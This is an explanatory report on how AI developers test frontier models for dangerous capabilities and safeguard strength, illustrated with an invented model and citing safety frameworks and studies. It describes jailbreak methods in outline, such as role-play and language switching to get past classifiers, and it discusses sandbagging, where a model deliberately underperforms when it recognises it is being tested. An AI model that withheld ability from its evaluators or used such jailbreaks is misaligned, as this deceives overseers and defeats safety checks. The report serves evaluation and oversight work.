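# How AI developers time their tests: repeated safeguard repair and retesting, and periodic reassessment of capabilities

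## Two questions about a model, and two testing cycles

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous uses before and after release. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a user if it had no safeguards. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model with its safeguards in place. Developers repeat both kinds of test, but for different reasons and at different times, and a reassuring result from one does not replace the other.

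In an invented example, a developer has just trained Alder, a chat model that can summarise biology papers, plan laboratory work and help find out why an experiment failed. Nearly everyone who wants this help is a student or a scientist, but the developer worries about someone with an undergraduate science degree and no specialist training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer's first question is whether Alder, with all its safeguards off, could help that person much more than textbooks and a search engine would. If it could, the second question is how much skill and persistence the person would need to get that help from the version on public sale.

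### "Cannot" and "is prevented from"

Testers run a capability evaluation to find out what Alder could do without safeguards. They take a version of the model whose safeguards are absent or switched off and give it tasks that stand in for steps toward a weapon.

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a capability. Alder's developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous exchanges), watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or give only vetted laboratories access to the full biology skills. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, adds "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the others effective over time. In a safeguard evaluation, testers turn on all the safeguards, try to get past them as an attacker would,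 and record how far they get.

If a tester asks the finished Alder about a dangerous pathogen and Alder refuses to answer, the developer learns almost nothing about what information Alder could provide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), explains that a model trained to refuse may still have the harmful capability, and that someone may later find a prompt that brings it out. In the passages METR excerpts, OpenAI therefore commits to running its capability evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds.

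*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses capability evaluations to establish whether safeguards are necessary, and attacks on those safeguards to establish whether they are sufficient. Each kind of test supports a different argument for release. A developer can argue inability, meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, or it can concede the capability and argue that its testers attacked the safeguards hard enough to show that they hold. The second argument is currently weaker because, although testers can measure how difficult it is to get at a dangerous capability, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

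The distinction matters if somebody steals the model. If Alder lacks the relevant knowledge, a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gains little that would help build a weapon. If Alder has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing. The classifier and account monitoring do not cover the stolen copy, because they run on the developer's servers.

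### Thresholds, frameworks and attackers

A developer compares the scores and expert judgments from a capability evaluation with a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits Alder closely. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR excerpts it, also concerns helping novices create known threats, with the tools available in 2021 as an explicit baseline.

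Companies define the same label differently. OpenAI reserves "Critical" in this field for a model that could help experts with dangerous new agents or run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. Microsoft also uses it for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person seeking a known weapon.

All of these definitions depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningful". The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended defining thresholds by testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for such tests to catch every risk reliably. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations would determine whether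 a model had crossed a threshold. For Alder, somebody will therefore have to use their judgment, and a borderline result will be open to dispute.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking its thresholds to the safeguards and decisions that follow from them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. If Alder's developer had one, a reader could look up in advance what the company had promised to do if it found that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

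In a safeguard evaluation, a red team of people or automated systems tries to defeat the safeguards on the developer's behalf. The team looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests that get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak than about a single leaked answer because a weapons project involves many steps. With a universal jailbreak, Alder's attacker could ask one dangerous question after another without finding a new jailbreak for each.

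### From the first test to sign-off

Frameworks differ in detail, but the basic sequence for a model like Alder runs as follows. (The results are as invented as the model.)

1. Testers give the unprotected Alder its biology tasks, with the tools and prompting that a capable attacker would use, and judge how much it adds to what a novice could manage alone.

2. The developer compares the result with its threshold. Alder may fall clearly short or clearly reach it. Quite often the evidence will be mixed: strong answers to written questions, say, and nothing solid on whether a novice could carry them out at a laboratory bench.

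3. If Alder reaches the threshold, or if the developer cannot rule out that it does, the developer builds safeguards to match. Treating "cannot rule out" like "yes" costs some money and some annoyed biologists if it turns out to be wrong. Treating it like "no" could put an unprotected weapons adviser on sale.

4. A red team attacks the protected model. Outside attackers may put in far more effort than any team the developer can hire, so Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened version of them. They also want the attackers separate from the people who built the defences, who would tend to share the same blind spots.

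5. The red team finds that a certain role-play gets Alder to answer eight of ten forbidden questions. The developer retrains the classifier and the team tries again. The role-play now fails, but the same questions in another language get through, so there is another repair and another retest. In a third round the team finds nothing in the hours it has. The developer then knows what a team of that skill could not do in that time, which is short of knowing that no way through exists.

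6. Named people or bodies sign off, which is to say that they record a decision that the model may move to its next stage of use. At OpenAI, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a Capabilities Report and a separate Safeguards Report, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether to deploy. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

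7. After release the developer watches for misuse and for new jailbreaks, and goes back to an earlier step when it finds something.

The order depends on the threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An uncertain result therefore had serious consequences for Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran additional evaluations, and on 1 September announced in *Path to Astra* that it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own employees), and another before it can move to external deployment.

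The result of the capability test determines whether the safeguard test happens at all, or at least how demanding it is. If testers underestimate Alder's capabilities in step 1, the developer may never build the strong safeguards, so no red team would test them. The release file would then show no obvious problem, and the later steps would not correct the mistake.

### Why the two cycles run at different speeds

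A capability finding applies to a model, the tools attached to it and the elicitation methods testers used. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The finding remains valid as long as none of these change. It becomes outdated when the developer trains Alder further or connects it to a search engine or laboratory software. In 2023, the UK government named both kinds of change, fine-tuning and access to new tools, as grounds for a new risk assessment. A finding also becomes outdated when someone discovers a better way to prompt the existing model. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do.

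The developer causes most of these events and can plan its tests around them. Progress in elicitation is the exception, because it builds up elsewhere while the model stays the same. This is one reason some frameworks add a regular time interval to their other triggers for testing.

A safeguard finding depends on what attackers know, which can change within hours. If someone posts a new jailbreak on a forum in the afternoon, by evening last month's red-team result no longer describes Alder's protections, even though the company has changed nothing. The AI Security Institute asks developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, even those that were robust at release, because new jailbreaks appear. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for this kind of threat but declines to guarantee it, because it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

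Repairs also put the earlier finding in doubt, because the old test didn't cover the retrained classifier. The new classifier may close the role-play gap but open another, or block so many legitimate questions from students that the developer loosens it a week later. Developers can therefore go through several rounds of attack, repair and retesting before a single release, while the capability result that prompted them stays the same.

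The division is not absolute. Safeguards are also reviewed on a schedule. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers, among other things, how effective its safeguards are. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also tests its protections continually, in part by paying outsiders who find jailbreaks, and had built an automated red-teaming system by October 2026. Capability tests can also recur several times within one training run. Microsoft's framework, in METR's excerpts, provides for an initial screening during pre-training (the long first phase of training), repeated when that phase ends and again before deployment. Google DeepMind may test various candidates for the same release.

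The two findings also interact, because a new capability result can make an old safeguard result inadequate even if the old result is still true. Suppose the developer puts Alder's old classifier, unchanged, in front of a much stronger successor. The classifier is no easier to beat than before, but an attacker who beats it now gains more, and better-equipped attackers have a reason to try. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry reflect this. For models that help novices with known weapons, it wants a strong case that attackers cannot reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards by jailbreaking. For models that could replace scarce world-class expertise in designing new weapons, it wants safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

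### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. The British government published its overview of emerging practice in October, ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, and OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put the necessary protections in place. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR could compare twelve published policies. All twelve included safeguards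 for deployment, seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and nine, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, stated when or how often evaluations take place.

METR also counted nine companies in March 2025, but that list included xAI and not Meta. The policies change too. Anthropic's had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework. A developer that repeats a test may therefore be comparing the result with a different threshold. The company passages that METR collects under the heading of timing and frequency deal mostly with capabilities. Several set an interval or a trigger for measuring again what a model can do, but none sets an interval for attacking its safeguards again.

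## How a scientific capability is elicited and measured

How often a developer can remeasure a capability depends on how long the measurement takes. A program can ask Alder a few hundred biology questions in days. A trial in which beginners attempt the work in a laboratory can take eight months from first session to published result, and by then the developer may have two newer models.

### What a developer can argue from a test

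*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, uses the term "relative capability assessment" for comparing a new model with one the developer has already assessed. If Alder scores below an older model on every biology test, and the older model was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can argue that Alder is too. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do something specific that experts think currently stops novices, such as working out why an experiment failed. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of a harmful project using harmless stand-ins, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures the difference between the two groups.

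Relative assessments are quick, and developers rely on them a good deal. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, noting that it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 (a system card reports how a developer tested a model), Anthropic similarly concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Comparing models this way is usually reasonable, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

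### Four kinds of test, from cheap to costly

Developers base these arguments on four kinds of test. The durations below come from the Forum and from UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The last column shows the schedule these durations allow, which no developer has promised to follow.

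| Test | What goes in | What evaluators score | Time | How often it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Written questions, many of them multiple-choice | Answers, against a key or rubric | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting | On every candidate model, and on snapshots during training |
| Long task | An open-ended problem, such as planning a procedure | The whole answer, against a rubric that experts wrote | A few days to about two weeks | On each major candidate |
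| Red-teaming by specialists | A scenario or a goal, and hours of an expert's time with the model | How far the model helped, in the expert's judgment | One to two weeks for a limited exercise, several weeks for a full one | Before major releases |
| Controlled trial | Two groups of people, only one of which has the model | The difference in their success | Several weeks or more | Now and then |

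Writing a good question set takes more work than running one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built one called TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online, so that a model could not have memorised them. They then introduced an error, described how the experiment turned out, and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept 52 procedures and had 12 independent experts answer one question on each. OpenAI compares a model with the expert at the 80th percentile of that group.

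A low score on such a set is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, if the evaluators have tried hard enough to draw it out. High scores, which are now common, are harder to interpret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. Once models score that high, the test can no longer show that they lack the ability. It also cannot show that a beginner would succeed with their help, because experts write the questions in their own vocabulary and include the relevant facts.

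Long tasks better reflect what a would-be attacker needs. In one of OpenAI's test sets, the model writes extended answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from first idea to release. Experts wrote the detailed rubrics, but a language model grades the answers. UK AISI also uses automatic graders, which it calibrates against human experts' scores. Most of the specialists' time therefore goes into the rubric, which developers can reuse on the next model.

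Red-teaming needs the specialists back each time. A virologist or chemist may spend the session finding out how much the model knows, rather than trying to defeat its protections as a red team does in safeguard testing. UK AISI distinguishes scenario-based probing, in which the expert asks for help with steps fixed in advance, from goal-based probing, in which the expert starts with a broad aim and sees how much progress the model can make towards it. Unlike a fixed question, an expert can follow up an odd answer. But experts usually try each scenario only once, so a bad result may be due to chance.

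A developer can use all four on one model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists multiple-choice biology sets, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming, and trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model's help. Based on this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping novices, and it released the model under stricter safeguards.

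More often, evaluators use quick tests to decide whether to run slower ones. UK AISI arranges its tests in three tiers and moves up when a lower tier turns up something surprising or worrying. The Forum describes developers skipping the detailed assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. Both practices save a lot of experts' time. But UK AISI lists as an open question how far results from one tier can stand in for the tier above, and in particular whether the quick tests miss dangerous abilities, in which case evaluators would not run the slower tests that would have found them.

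### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial at a laboratory bench ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off, which does not undo a model's training to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

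Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no procedures, so they had to work out the steps themselves and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues decided before the trial began that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short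 of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

Because so few people finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is more likely than none, but the success rate with access could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than two and a half times as high. This analysis deserves less weight because they turned to it only after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

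Nine completions are very little evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not rule out help that would matter to a biosecurity official, but it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

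The trial supplied an equipped laboratory, materials and clear goals. A real attacker would face obstacles in getting these, as the Forum points out about such studies in general. Supplying them probably raised success in both groups, but it also left out tasks such as acquiring materials, where a model might have been of some use.

Another limit is the trial's age. The models changed even during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, and by September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that OpenAI assessed it as High in biology and chemistry. Nobody in the trial had used a comparable model. Hong and colleagues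 also warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The Forum's answer to the cost and delay is to run such trials periodically to measure the risk from models in general, and then apply the findings to particular models. UK AISI likewise uses studies with people to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. For Alder, this would mean running the old question sets on both Alder and the trial's models. The developer could still learn something from the trial if Alder scored about the same as those models, but if it scored far higher, the developer would be extrapolating from people who had used a weaker model.

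### Why the screen and the bench disagree

Zhang and colleagues used some of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, in a study of computer-based biology problems and got very different results. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also outperformed experts on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline. That comparison may favor the novices, since they had ample time and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

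The ratio of the two numbers is not meaningful, because Zhang and colleagues scored answers, whereas Hong and colleagues scored living cells, DNA and virus. The contrast is still informative. People in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Beginners may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences, and participants with access to the models requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without.

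The users' skill also limited the results. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them. A trial with human participants therefore measures a model and its users' skill together, and that skill improves with practice. An evaluator who tests the model alone avoids that problem but is then solely responsible for eliciting its ability.

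### Elicitation, one step at a time

If Alder's first score on a troubleshooting test were poor, its evaluators would work through roughly these steps before concluding that it lacks the ability.

Developers first remove refusals, which can hide a model's capabilities. They do this with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The Forum describes developers keeping such versions purely for assessment, because even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the released version of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded compliance and improved its biology, it scored above the expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues also scored refusals as zero when they measured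 unaided models on one set of virology tasks, so those baselines may understate the models' capabilities.

Next, evaluators refine the prompt by rewriting the instructions, adding worked examples and asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. A model that must produce a multi-stage plan in one go may make mistakes that it would avoid by reasoning first. Newer models often reason this way by default, and the evaluator then chooses how much reasoning to allow. Wallace and colleagues used the highest setting. The Forum adds that anyone comparing two models should prompt both the same way, or a difference in prompting will look like a difference in ability.

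Then the evaluators let the model try more than once. In best-of-N testing, the model makes N attempts and the evaluator counts a success if any of them is right. Suppose Alder solves a certain problem on 10% of attempts. It fails on 90%, so if the attempts are independent, it fails ten times running with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

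A model that looks weak at one attempt solves the problem about two times in three at ten.

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer and that the attempts are independent. A user who can't recognise it and picks one of the ten answers at random has only a 10% chance of being right. Taking the most common answer doesn't usually help either when the right one is in the minority. Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of vote on a multiple-choice biology test and found no improvement. The attempts also might not be independent. A 10% average over many problems might mean that Alder always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts don't help.

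Successful attempts are easier to recognize in some fields than in others. Many cybersecurity tests hide a "flag", a string of characters that the model finds only if its attack works, so finding it shows that the attempt succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a professional-level set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage this when searching public code for flaws in private, but that it might deter one who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system. In biology, an attacker without expert knowledge may have to run an experiment to find out which of ten plans is sound, and each run takes time and materials. The best-of-ten score is therefore likely to exaggerate Alder's help to a novice, though it may be about right for a trained biologist who can spot the good plan by reading.

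In the fourth step, evaluators give the model tools by connecting it to a search engine, files or scientific software. They usually do this through scaffolding, a program around the model that passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. A model with web access may look up the answers, so OpenAI blocked the websites that it knew contained them. This step is the most likely to make a result outdated because, as the Forum notes, a model that fails a test may pass it with tools released later.

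The last method is fine-tuning, or further training on material from the field in question. A serious attacker with a copy of the model could do this, so an evaluator who wants to know the worst case has to do it first. But fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to overstate the model's ability. If they train Alder on the same problems they later use to test it, the score will partly measure memory. UK AISI therefore keeps its elicitation tasks separate from its test tasks.

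The Forum recommends matching elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their money, skills and alternatives. A beginner with an account on Alder's public website can keep rewording questions but can't retrain the model. If the developer publishes the weights, a skilled stranger can retrain the model and pass the result on to the beginner.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

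OpenAI faced that problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. It could not recall the model after release, so Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack on it. They assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could retrain an existing model but not build an equally capable one from scratch.

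They first trained the model not to refuse requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its performance on general science questions. For the biology version, they continued training with a web browser and a mixture of public and internal biology datasets, one of which targeted the model's weakest area, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained a separate cybersecurity version on hacking puzzles.

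The biology version improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could use the browser. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others, and the two scored about the same on outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The cybersecurity version barely improved. None of the additional methods Wallace and colleagues tried for cybersecurity, including repeated sampling at each step, added more than four percentage points.

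According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI then released the gpt-oss models.

The study is good evidence of what a single, well-funded retraining effort could do in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence of the most that retraining could achieve. Wallace and colleagues point out that their datasets were fairly small and their scaffolding simple, and that further training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have restored some missing knowledge. The argument also relies partly on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High too. But the company was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High, so o3 may not have been far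 below that level.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, which they did not fine-tune. The comparison therefore probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to publish.

### Which version did the testers use?

Readers of a system card need to know whether the developer kept training the model after the tests, and whether refusals lowered the scores. A card may cover only one of these. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers' 2025 models and found statements that the final rounds of testing used the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6. It found no mention of biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

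Testing the released version ensures that the model doesn't change between testing and release, but that version can still refuse tasks. Anthropic's evaluators also tested helpful-only variants of Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported separate results for the helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 in a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused.

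In *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology. It still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but acknowledged that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

Because of time pressure, evaluators often have to test a snapshot of the model taken before training ends. The Forum says that some developers are exploring automated checks that a later version is still close enough to the snapshot, but that these checks are not yet reliable. The tests can also change. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), along with results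 from the updated tests. A later score on these tests would not be comparable with the original one.

### When the score is too low

Under-elicitation means that a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. Haste can cause it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one evaluation late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and step-by-step prompting. The calculation above shows how much omitting one of these techniques could matter. OpenAI took more care with GPT-5. Because the standard reasoning model was close to the High threshold in biology, the company also tested a version that uses more computation in parallel.

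The Forum advises evaluators to ask why a model failed. If the cause was the evaluator's own mistake, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, the evaluator should fix it and run the test again. A particular attacker might overcome other failures in some circumstances. Only the failures that remain count as real limits of the model. To allow for later progress in elicitation, the Forum also suggests leaving a margin below the threshold or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

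A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This is most worrying when the model can also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it could then hold back in tests and perform fully in use. The usual elicitation methods, such as better prompts, may not help if the model already knows the answer and is withholding it. Fine-tuning should be more effective, because training that rewards correct answers directly counteracts holding back, but a developer can't easily prove that it has worked.

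Developers now check whether models deliberately underperform on evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. Another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model was considering them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of the check as "lightweight", which seems fair. A grader reading transcripts can catch a refusal or a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer, but it would have more trouble catching a plausible mistake that the model made on purpose without revealing its intent.

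Anthropic went further in testing Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists behavioural tests filtered for realism, monitoring during pilot use, and an attempt to study evaluation awareness inside the network. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth and awareness of its own situation, and found that it did not reach the levels in the company's framework. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research topic, and its framework sets no thresholds for it.

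A simpler warning sign is an implausible score. The Forum advises closer testing when a model does unexpectedly badly on early indicators, as well as when it does unexpectedly well. If Alder writes excellent plans for making a vaccine but makes mistakes with the same techniques in a question about a pathogen, its evaluators should suspect the test or the model before accepting the low score. This check works only if the model is inconsistent. Many of the other checks depend on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their visible reasoning, but thezvi doubts that anyone should rely on that, because it might stop when it matters most.

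## When capability evaluations are repeated

A capability result goes out of date however well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, so developers write rules for when to measure again. These rules use four triggers: an increase in effective compute, the passing of time, a new release, and new evidence such as an incident. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if a developer adopts a method that gets the same result with half the compute, and uses as much compute as before, its effective compute doubles.

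### What each trigger would catch

Suppose Alder's developer tests it in December and puts it on sale in January. In March the developer connects Alder to laboratory software. In May people on a forum find a way to prompt it that gets much better help with failed experiments. In July the developer finishes training Birch, a successor with five times Alder's effective compute, and the developer's own researchers start using Birch. Birch goes on sale in October. In November a university reports that a student with no laboratory training used Alder's advice to complete a procedure that the evaluators had thought too difficult for a beginner.

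A rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute would require one before Birch finished training, since Birch would pass four times Alder's effective compute on the way to five. The rule would not require a test for the laboratory software or the forum's prompts, because neither involved training. This gap has grown since companies stopped relying mainly on bigger training runs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

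Under a six-month rule, evaluators would test Alder in June with its laboratory software and, if they had read the forum, the better prompts. A time-based rule can catch changes that nobody thought to list in advance. But by June Alder would have had the software for three months, and the next test would come in December, two months after Birch went on sale. If little changed in six months, the rule would still take up the virologists' time to confirm an old result.

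If the developer tests only before releases, it will test Birch by October. That is a sensible deadline for assessing the risk of public misuse, because the public can't use the model earlier. But by then the company's own researchers would have been using Birch for three months, and a thief could have copied it. The developer might also never test Alder again, unless it decides that adding laboratory software counts as a release.

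The university's report is a reason to retest Alder in November, when none of the other rules would require it. New evidence is the best trigger for correcting a mistake in the original test. But it is slow to reach the developer, because someone has to get unexpected help from the model, notice it and report it, and in biology the first clear incident could be an attack.

To cover Alder's whole year, a developer would have to combine these triggers and let someone order a test for other reasons. Anthropic did this in its 2025 policy, which had compute and time triggers and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer discretion to call for a full assessment.

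### What the frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all started with a multiple of effective compute, and none of them uses one now.

| Framework | When a new assessment falls due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, beta version (December 2023) | After a more than twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
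| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (May 2024) | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Before deployment of each model that the framework covers |
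| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 | Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model; again for a later version if its new abilities could undermine the case for release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model or a riskier internal one |
| Microsoft | During pre-training, at its end and before deployment |
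| Amazon | Before deployment, and before a major update that could meaningfully raise a deployed model's capabilities |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, evaluators first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had built up. Anthropic said it measured fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a more precise way to estimate their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

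If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to apply stronger safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need the next level of safeguards as well.

Google's current framework, published on 17 April 2026, no longer uses the first version's sixfold step or three-month interval. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It runs another full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk.

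Google's evaluators look for such improvements at the end of each post-training run (training that follows pre-training). They consider the version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and they may add short versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This should work well for an update that makes Alder better at everything. But if the developer trained Alder only to troubleshoot experiments, its general benchmark scores might barely change. The short biology tests would probably detect the improvement, but Google does not commit to running them every time.

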